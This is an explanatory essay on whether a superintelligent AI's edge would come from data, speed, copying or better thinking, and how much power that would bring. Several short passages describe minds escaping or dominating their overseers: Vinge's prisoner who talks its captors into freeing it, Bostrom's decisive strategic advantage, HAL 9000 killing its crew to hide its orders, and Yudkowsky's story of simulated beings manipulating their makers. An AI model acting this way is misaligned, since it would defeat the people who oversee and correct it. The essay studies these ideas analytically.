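# Is a superhuman AI's advantage only more data and faster processing, and how much power would it give?

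## What "smarter than a human" could mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, but neither is a superintelligence because each does only one thing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a very high threshold. Its superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

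Definitions of this kind specify how well a system performs, but not how it does so. A machine might meet them by thinking much as people do, but much faster and with far more knowledge. Or it might think in a way that a person could not learn, however much extra time or reading they had. Writers have debated these two possibilities since at least the early 1990s.

### Faster minds and stronger minds

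In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weak superhumanity".

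Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he could not say precisely what it would be. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

The dog example makes it plausible that some gaps between minds do not close with time. It doesn't establish that there is such a gap between humans and smarter minds, since people have language, writing and mathematics, and dogs have none of these. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the strong model was the better guide to what would follow.

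In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a particular brain in software) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. These times fit the speedup, since ten hours of reading would take under four seconds, and four years of round-the-clock work would take about three and a half hours. A falling teacup would seem to such a mind to take hours to reach the carpet.

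A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Companies and academic fields are modest human versions, and a machine version might be ten thousand copies of one program, each checking a different part of a large body of software. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that this form is strong on tasks that split into parts which different workers can do at once. Many tasks don't split well. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide therefore suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task. Groups do bring a variety of approaches, but one fast mind could try them in turn.

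A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at the work they can do. Bostrom illustrates this by comparing typical humans with other animals, and with people who lack a particular mental capacity. A person recognises a friend across a street at once because the brain has machinery dedicated to seeing, but the same person has to work through computer code line by line. An AI with machinery as good for code as ours is for faces might see the fault in a program just as directly.

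The same guide compares the forms to bakers, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Bostrom also thought that each form is suited to different tasks at the outset (he called this its direct reach), but that any of them could eventually build the others, so they could all indirectly accomplish the same things. We can't infer from this which advantage a given system has now.

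### Four advantages and a test

Bostrom's division leaves knowledge without a place of its own, and for today's systems, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, that is an awkward omission. Four things can hide inside the phrase "more capable":

- A data advantage: the system has learned from, or can consult, far more recorded information than any human.
- A speed advantage: it does the same thinking in less time.
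- A collective advantage: many copies of it work in parallel and share what they learn.
- A quality advantage: it reaches better results than a human from the same information and the same amount of thinking.

In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as the later book, Bostrom had already distinguished speed and copying from "qualitative" advantages, meaning better architectures and learning algorithms. He wrote that these qualitative advantages were harder to predict and might matter more than processing power or memory.

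A single success rarely shows which advantage produced it. If an AI answers a hard tax question better than an experienced accountant, it may have absorbed every published ruling, done a month's worth of reasoning in a minute, or run a thousand copies that each tried a different reading of the law. One could test for any other advantage by giving the accountant the same rulings and enough time to do as much thinking as all the copies did together. If the AI's answer is still better, it has a quality advantage; otherwise, its advantage lay in data, speed or numbers.

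People already differ in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the examples of Ramanujan and Einstein, who outshone graduate students of similar calculating ability. It also describes hypothetical AI researchers that spend the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes on one problem, and others optimised for research in a way that evolution never optimised us. The extra lifetimes are only a difference in quantity, but the optimisation, if it worked, would show up on the test.

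People may, however, be ahead in learning efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in humans and machines, people evolved a kind of memory that can learn from a single event and generalise from principles because experience is scarce. A language model can handle many of the tasks for which people need that memory because it has trained on so much data that new cases fall within its statistical coverage, so the two may give the same answer. But on this account, the person would do better if the model had only as much data as one person meets in a lifetime.

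### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds it text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A further stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage matters for the data advantage because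 the attempts are new data that no human wrote. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, and Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the clear practical weaknesses of today's models.

A model also uses computing when it answers a question. The text of the question passes through a stack of layers, about a hundred in a typical large model, which produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Each token therefore gets roughly the same amount of computing, so a model has to produce more tokens to think harder about a problem. It can write out intermediate steps in one long chain before it gives an answer. It can also search for an answer by generating many separate candidates, checking them and keeping the best one. Separate attempts can run at the same time on more machines, but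 a long chain takes time because each token depends on those before it.

### Why processor speed is not thinking speed

The usual case for a large speed advantage starts from hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second. The ratio is ten million, which is the figure in Bostrom's chapter for how much faster digital components are than neurons.

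The factor of ten million applies to individual parts, however, and a thought takes many operations. If a machine needs *k* sequential steps to do the work of one neural firing, it thinks ten million divided by *k* times faster than a person. That is ten thousand times faster if *k* is a thousand, but only ten times faster if *k* is a million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, calculate a speed advantage of a factor of 10,000. They assume that transistors switch a billion times a second, that neurons fire a hundred times a second, and that each firing takes a thousand transistor operations in series to match. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that the thousand is meant to illustrate how fast the abstract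 work of human-style thinking could in principle go, not to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. It also covers only the signal that a neuron sends. They note that scientists have no consensus on how much computation goes into the neuron's "decision" to fire, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

Existing systems run far below that rate. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) estimated how fast a large language model could produce one stream of text on the graphics chips of the time. The chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but the chip does almost nothing useful in one tick. A language model's basic operation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A model with a hundred layers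 needs at least two hundred of these in sequence, which takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. That is close to the speed at which people read and perhaps twenty times faster than a person types, whereas a computer multiplies long numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person.

Erdil's figures describe the hardware and software of early 2024, and he did not offer them as a limit. *llms can be faster*, a note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, warns against judging the possible speed of human-level AI by how slowly a chatbot prints its replies, and cites chips designed for very low delay. In the comments under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on such chips argued that circuits dedicated to a single model could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need some 300,000 times more silicon. Erdil found this quite speculative, partly because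 signals need time to cross so much hardware. The engineer thought that nobody would build it for ordinary use, since the same silicon earns more in slower, shared machines. So the 10,000-fold figure is best read as a claim about what physics allows, and how much of that speed engineers achieve will depend on cost and design.

The same calculation shows that the equal-thinking test needs a unit for "the same amount" of thinking. Erdil estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and that a model needs between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. For each second the person gets, the model gets 50 tokens if we match them by time, but between 1,000 and 10,000 if we match them by arithmetic. The estimate for the brain is rough, but the choice of unit changes the model's allowance at least twentyfold, which could be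 enough to turn a human win into a machine win. Anyone who claims that a machine did better "with the same effort" therefore needs to state the unit.

### Advantage and power

Much of the interest in superintelligence comes from the further claim that it would be powerful. Strategic power here means the ability to get one's way against others who resist, over resources, institutions and events. Bostrom's 2014 book calls the extreme form a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI could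 cause a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, for example by wrecking a civilisation and perishing along with it.

What an AI's advantage consists of and how much power it brings are separate questions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the power to be overwhelming, but they accept in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always translate directly into more power. Vinge's prisoner has no quality advantage and still escapes from the house. A mind with a large quality advantage could achieve very little if nobody acted on its advice, or if its plans all had to wait years for experimental results.

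## The view that the advantage is data, speed and copying

Someone can expect AI to far outperform people and still deny that it would think any better than they do. A machine that had read everything, thought a thousand times faster than a person and ran in a million copies would beat a human expert in most contests, even if the quality of its thinking were no better. Some defenders of this view argue that no mind could have a thought that is permanently out of human reach. Others examine the advantages that AI researchers describe and conclude that they all come from data, speed or copying.

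### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, gives an argument of the first sort in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that aspects of reality may lie beyond our brains just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the relevant passages, which amount to this:

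1. Human brains and ordinary computers are computationally universal. Given enough time and memory, either can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. If another mind understood something that we could not, the cause would be either its greater speed and memory or some further ability.
3. We can make up for a lack of speed or memory with tools, as people have long done with pencil and paper.
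4. If no tool could make up for the further ability, part of the world would be inexplicable to us. Deutsch thinks that this claim is as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural.
5. So humans can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

The argument starts from the theory of computation. Every computer repeats a small set of basic operations, and in 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine could imitate any other by working through a description of it step by step. An old laptop could therefore run today's largest language models if it had enough storage. If a model needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, a laptop doing a billion operations a second would take about 17 minutes to produce each token, but it would give the same answers as a data centre.

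In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied the argument to AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He wrote that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both. He called it a fallacy to think AGIs uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, since the same technology would speed up human thought. He did not expect current methods to produce AGI, and wrote that developers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. That claim looks more doubtful now, because developers train language models this way and Genewein and colleagues list new mathematical proofs among the models' recent output. Deutsch could reply that a person still chose the problems.

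In *David Deutsch* (2022), an interview about universality with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considered a person who has plenty of speed and memory but lacks a specialised part of the brain, such as one for love or mathematical insight. He said that any such part connects to the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, as every other part does. A device that computed the right signals could therefore do the same job and give the person the missing ability. He also guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect, although he thought that making them would be highly immoral.

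This makes the argument much harder to refute, but it also changes what the argument is about. Vinge's rewired dog is a similar case. Even if we could rebuild an ape until it could follow quantum theory, the ape cannot follow it now, and more time alone would not change that. People today could likewise lack an ability that an AI has, even if some future implant could supply it. The AI would have a quality advantage over us until someone built the implant.

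Patel cited a literacy survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level, where people cannot do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked Deutsch whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought that they could in principle. Brain damage aside, he attributed differences between people to what they have learned and want to learn. He recalled that when relatives of his had to emigrate, they quickly picked up languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but he offered no evidence for such a trait, and he accepted that the difference might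 be in the hardware.

Patel had rejected the theory two weeks earlier in *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, one of his *Essays*, arguing that it cannot explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Deutsch can say that the less able person could still reach the same ideas eventually. But if inherited features of the brain make some people better thinkers, two minds with the same range of possible thoughts can still differ greatly, and for life, in how well they think.

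### What a person could understand in time

Universality concerns what a person could understand with unlimited time and memory. Deutsch told Patel that nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe, and he insisted on distinguishing limits of time and memory from limits of computational capacity. The theory of computation needs that distinction, but it means we can't infer from universality which of two minds will reach an answer first, or whether a human would reach it within a lifetime.

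The gap in speed can be very large. A person could in principle run a language model by hand, but at one operation a second, without a break, a token that needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations would take about 32,000 years. In Deutsch's sense, the person and the machine have the same range, but this would not help the person in a negotiation, a war or a race to patent a drug. The person would fall further behind on plans with many steps, because the possibilities multiply at each step. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of a category mistake on these grounds. All general-purpose computers have the same theoretical range, but nobody concludes from this that they are equally capable.

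Deutsch answers that humans can have the faster hardware too. The strength of this answer depends on how soon they get it. An AI can move to a faster chip as soon as someone installs it, but a brain can't, and Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. For now, people use faster computers through their eyes and fingers. Genewein and colleagues accept that better computers also help humans collect and process more data, but expect AIs to gain disproportionately. Deutsch may be right about the long run, but people could still lose badly in the years before their brains caught up.

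### Whether following the steps is understanding

Someone who spent 32,000 years computing a token by hand would learn nothing about the subject of the text. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* uses it against the claim that pencil and paper can extend human understanding without limit. He adds that he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false. The child could have performed every operation, but he would not have known why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out the rules again if he forgot them.

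Deutsch could reply to this, because he does not equate understanding with computation. In the 2019 essay, he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because he took the results back into his head and reasoned further with them. If a tool is too separate from the mind for that, technology could gradually integrate it until the person no longer regarded it as a tool. The commenter with the kindergarten story accepts that a future version of himself, extended in this way, could come to understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could explain it to him as he is today.

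The reply creates a problem, because Turing's result is about computation. If understanding is something more, the result does not show that humans can understand everything. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but a person who wants an explanation has to come up with one. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that humans are universal explainers, and his book is more tentative here. In one of the passages in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he calls it a "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and grants that there could conceivably be other levels of universality.

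The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, the charge of supernaturalism, which is too weak to support it. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but the theory isn't supernatural, since physicists can explain it. Something could similarly be explicable to an AI and not to us. Deutsch's best response, from the interview with Patel, is that anyone who declares something impossible should explain why, as mathematicians can for propositions that no procedure can decide. Nobody has done this for a particular thought that humans can't have. But a human could hardly be expected to produce an example of such a thought, and the lack of one is a reason not to assume a barrier but doesn't prove that there is none.

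### Better equipment

The other defence of the view comes from Bernard Jennings, who argues that researchers who predict superintelligence describe only "super-equipped intelligence", which is the same cognitive architecture with better resources and faster execution. One of his examples is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg points out that processor clocks run faster than neurons fire, that signals travel at 30 metres a second in the brain and at the speed of light in electronics, and that the brain uses 20 watts while data centres use hundreds of megawatts. Jennings accepts all of this, but thinks the difference is like that between a bicycle and a dragster, which both travel on wheels.

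He also proposes a test for anything more than this. If a system produced an output that it could not in principle explain to people, however much time and background they had, Jennings would not call the output intelligent, and suspects that it might be noise. He compares it to a proof that no other mathematician can follow, whose author has failed to communicate a proof. This test is reasonable for proofs, because a proof is meant to convince others, but much less reasonable for things that people can judge by their results. If an AI designed a series of drugs that cured patients, and nobody could follow its reasoning, we would hardly call the designs noise. People might learn the method later, as chess grandmasters have learned from the program AlphaZero, but the drugs would work in the meantime. The test also has the same gap as Deutsch's argument, because an explanation that takes three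 hundred years to follow is still possible "in principle" and would pass.

The test is based on a theory that intelligence has a ceiling. Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, which roughly means using limited resources to make sense of incomplete or conflicting information and demands. He claims there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this, and that once a system has tuned all eight as well as possible, more computing power makes it faster and broader but gives it no new kind of thought.

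In the short version of his argument, Jennings asserts that there are eight modes and leaves the derivation to a longer paper. The modes are supposed to arise from three types of constraint (on resources, information and structure) and four mechanisms (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation). These give twelve combinations, so reaching eight requires dropping or merging some, and the case for a ceiling depends on whether there are good reasons for doing so. Jennings challenges critics to describe a ninth mode and says he cannot conceive of one. That is weak evidence that none exists, since we would expect a human to fail to imagine a non-human way of thinking whether or not there is one.

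Even if Jennings is right about the eight modes, a system that had tuned them better than humans have would have a quality advantage. He allows systems to differ in how well they have tuned the modes, and treats self-improvement as a way of tuning them better. He does not try to show that humans are already close to the best possible tuning, which he would have to do to rule out such an advantage.

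Jennings's conclusion about danger could hold even if his theory is wrong. He expects "familiar dysfunction" at the scale of a civilisation and at electronic speed, and illustrates it with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to make the mission succeed and to hide its purpose from the crew, and resolves the conflict by killing them. A person who responded badly to contradictory orders would usually do limited damage, and others would have hours or days to step in. An AI in control of a power grid might act within milliseconds. Jennings finds this frightening but manageable, because engineers can study familiar kinds of failure before they happen at scale. He does not predict whether scale and speed alone would bring overwhelming power.

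*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious. Such a system would differ from a human in more than data, speed and copying, even if it were no better than a human overall. Its failures may be unfamiliar, so engineers who looked only for human kinds of failure could miss the ones that mattered.

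### How copies pool what they learn

The claim that researchers describe only advantages in equipment largely fits Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. The abstract of his Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture for the University of Bristol describes language models as understanding language in much the same way as we do. It lists two huge advantages they have, which are that they can survive the destruction of their hardware and that copies can share what they learn. However, Hinton has also suggested that future systems will have thoughts that humans could never conceive.

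A brain learns by adjusting its connections to suit its own neurons. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. One person can't copy a connection strength into another person's head, because it would be meaningless in a brain with different wiring. The learner has to imitate what the teacher says and does until similar knowledge forms, a process Hinton calls slow and painful.

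Two copies of a digital network are identical, so any given parameter plays the same part in both. This lets them learn together:

1. Each copy reads different data and works out how it would change every parameter.
2. The copies send one another these proposed changes.
3. Every copy applies the average. If there are *N* copies and they propose changes *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*N*</sub> to a parameter, each of them changes it by (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*.

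The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned from all the data. With the basic training method, the averaged change is the same one that a single copy would have computed from all the data at once. A thousand copies can therefore read in a day what would take one copy nearly three years. The benefit levels off because once the average is based on enough data, adding more copies barely changes it.

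In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average what they have learned. If speech carries about forty bits a second, a person would have to talk nonstop for some 800 years to transmit as much. In the Bristol abstract, Hinton says that digital networks are "millions of times more efficient" than people at sharing information, and gives this as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

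These figures measure what the copies transmit, which is much more than what they learn, because most of the proposed changes are tiny and many overlap. A short sentence can also teach a listener a lot if she has the background to use it. The averaging happens during training, so the copies that answer the public's questions do not normally learn from one another in this way. They can exchange text, as people do, and developers can use records of their work to train the next version.

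Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For instance, a medical record might show that a doctor prescribed a drug, but not that she chose it because the patient looked pale. A model trained on such records could learn to prescribe the drug to the wrong people.

### DeepMind's six advantages

Genewein and colleagues give a fuller list of six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence. The list is a good check on the idea that the advantage is only data, speed and copying.

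| Advantage | What it allows | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Faster reasoning, or more reasoning in parallel | Speed, and in part copying |
| Working memory and memorisation | Memorising much of the internet, and keeping far more in mind at once | Data, except for working memory |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | None of the three |
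| Lossless replication | Copying, pausing and restoring a system with everything it has learned | Copying |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Averaging changes, and replaying what other copies met | Copying and data |

Substrate independence helps a system survive and gain more speed. It doesn't count as data, speed or copying, but it isn't better thinking either. Working memory is a more serious exception. People can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, which limits the connections they notice. Suppose three of a thousand tax rulings contradict one another when taken together, though no two of them do. An accountant who checked the rulings three at a time would have about 166 million combinations to go through, which would take nearly 1,400 working years at a minute each. A model with all thousand rulings in its working memory has a speed advantage if it makes the same comparisons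 in parallel, but a quality advantage if it can spot the contradiction without going through the combinations. Deutsch would put both advantages down to a human shortage of memory that a tool could fix, but a notebook doesn't fix the accountant's shortage, because she can still look at only a few entries at a time.

More capacity may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep models of the world, and useful abstractions, because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine with much higher bandwidth might not need such abstractions, and so might not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, we can't assume that increasing a machine's capacity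 would leave its way of thinking unchanged.

The list is also meant to collect only advantages that grow with more computing power or better hardware. A better method of learning or reasoning would not qualify, so its absence from the list is not evidence that no such method exists.

The report's forecast of computing power is the best support for the view that quantity will be enough, but it also includes better methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a given sum buys grows 1.5-fold a year, that investment grows 2.5-fold, and that improved algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Together these give growth of about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years of this would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough in principle to replace each copy that can run today with more copies than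 there are people. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that more advanced models may need much more computing per copy. The threefold gain from algorithms comes from getting more out of the same hardware, and if it continued for ten years it would account for a factor of about 59,000.

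## The view that better thinking is a separate advantage

Some people believe an AI could outthink us without being faster or knowing more, because minds also differ in how well they think. Two chess players, for example, can know the same openings and study the same position for ten minutes, yet choose moves of very different strength. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, which describes better cognition as a gain on top of faster thinking and copying.

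### Knowing where to look

In search, we can calculate how much good judgement helps. Suppose a game offers 35 legal moves at every turn, roughly the average in chess. A program that examines every possibility has to consider 35 positions to look one move ahead, 1,225 to look two moves ahead and 35<sup>*d*</sup> to look *d* moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Making its computer a thousand times faster lets it look only log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9, moves further ahead.

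Suppose another program identifies the five moves worth examining in each position and examines only those. If both programs have time for 1.5 million positions, the exhaustive one can search four moves ahead, while the selective one can search eight, because 5<sup>8</sup> is only about 390,000. The exhaustive program would need a computer 1.5 million times faster to search that far in the same time.

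Judgement takes time, however, and it sometimes discards the best move. If picking the five moves makes each position take a thousand times longer, the selective program can examine only 1,500 positions and sees between four and five moves ahead, hardly further than the exhaustive program. But the selective program gains more from extra computing. On a machine fast enough for exhaustive search to reach eight moves, it would reach thirteen, even if each position still took a thousand times longer.

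Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from directing the search better, for example with rules of thumb or with learned estimates of how promising a position is, as in AlphaZero. They add that a large model can store the results of earlier searches. A program's advantage in quality during a game may therefore come from an enormous quantity of computing done beforehand.

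### A general measure of intelligence

Skill at choosing chess moves is of little use outside chess. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across every kind of situation that a computer could simulate. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a guess of two wins 81 per cent of the time and a guess of one only 18 per cent. Nobody tells the player about the bias. A player who notices it after ten tosses will earn more than a player who needs a hundred, so the game rewards learning efficiency.

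The Legg-Hutter measure adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- *μ* is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
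- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- Υ(*π*), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

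Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent needs some such principle because more than one hypothesis always fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

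The measure ranks some agents in an unexpected order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action worked after each observation, and usually repeats it, would score higher.

### The best possible learner

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It works as follows:

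1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one a starting probability in proportion to 2<sup>−*K*</sup>.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. It works out the total reward it could expect from every possible way of acting from then on, averaged over the hypotheses.
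4. It takes the first action of the best plan, and then repeats the process.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment and there are infinitely many hypotheses to consider. It is useful as an upper bound. For any fixed amount of data there is a best possible average result, so a learner that falls short of it could in principle do better without more data. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible, on average over all computable environments.

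This is a strong reason to reject the idea that only the amount of data matters, but a weaker reason to believe in a quality advantage, because AIXI also has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter deliberately left how much computation an agent uses out of their definition. They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. An agent can therefore score higher on their measure by learning from less data, but using less computation doesn't raise its score.

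A real learner might close some of the gap to AIXI by thinking for longer. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that get closer to AIXI as they receive more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. These gains would not count as quality on the equal-thinking test. As in the chess calculation, the practical case for better thinking is that brute force soon requires too much computing power.

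The theory also gives no estimate of how far humans are from the bound. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and suggested that some learning algorithms might do about as well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is uncomputable, so Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by testing an agent on a large random sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

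A more serious problem is that the score depends on the reference computer. A description written for one computer will run on another if we add a translation program, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference computer was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its starting probabilities come from one reference computer and the scoring weights come from another, suitably chosen one.

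People also care about this world more than about the average of all computable ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system would do better on Earth, though worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights and the claim that AIXI is the best learner both lose their justification.

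### How much a few observations can reveal

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about learning from little data in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After about six weeks, people have received roughly four million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Another grid arrives ten years later, and then another.

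Between grids, the whole civilisation works on the data. People infer that the grids are pictures of a space with five dimensions, and they use the third grid to correct their theory of how objects there accelerate. Much later they realise that our universe is a simulation and that the beings who run it are rather stupid. Humanity learns to manipulate them, gets access to their internet and has one of them mix chemicals that grow into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

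The humans in the story are cleverer than we are, but their main advantage is time, because the whole planet has ten years to think about each picture. The story therefore illustrates how thinking can make up for scarce data, and a fast enough civilisation might do the same without thinking any better than we do. But Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

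He bases this on a limit from probability theory. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* perfectly informative bits could single out one hypothesis from 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely ones. If an 8,000-bit program could state the laws of physics, 8,000 such bits would be enough to identify that program, and a single webcam frame holds millions of bits.

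But few of those bits are informative about gravity. A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that a very expensive camera records almost nothing useful with its lens cap on. An AI that watched two apples fall would see them accelerate side by side, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but over ten seconds the attraction would move each one only about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.

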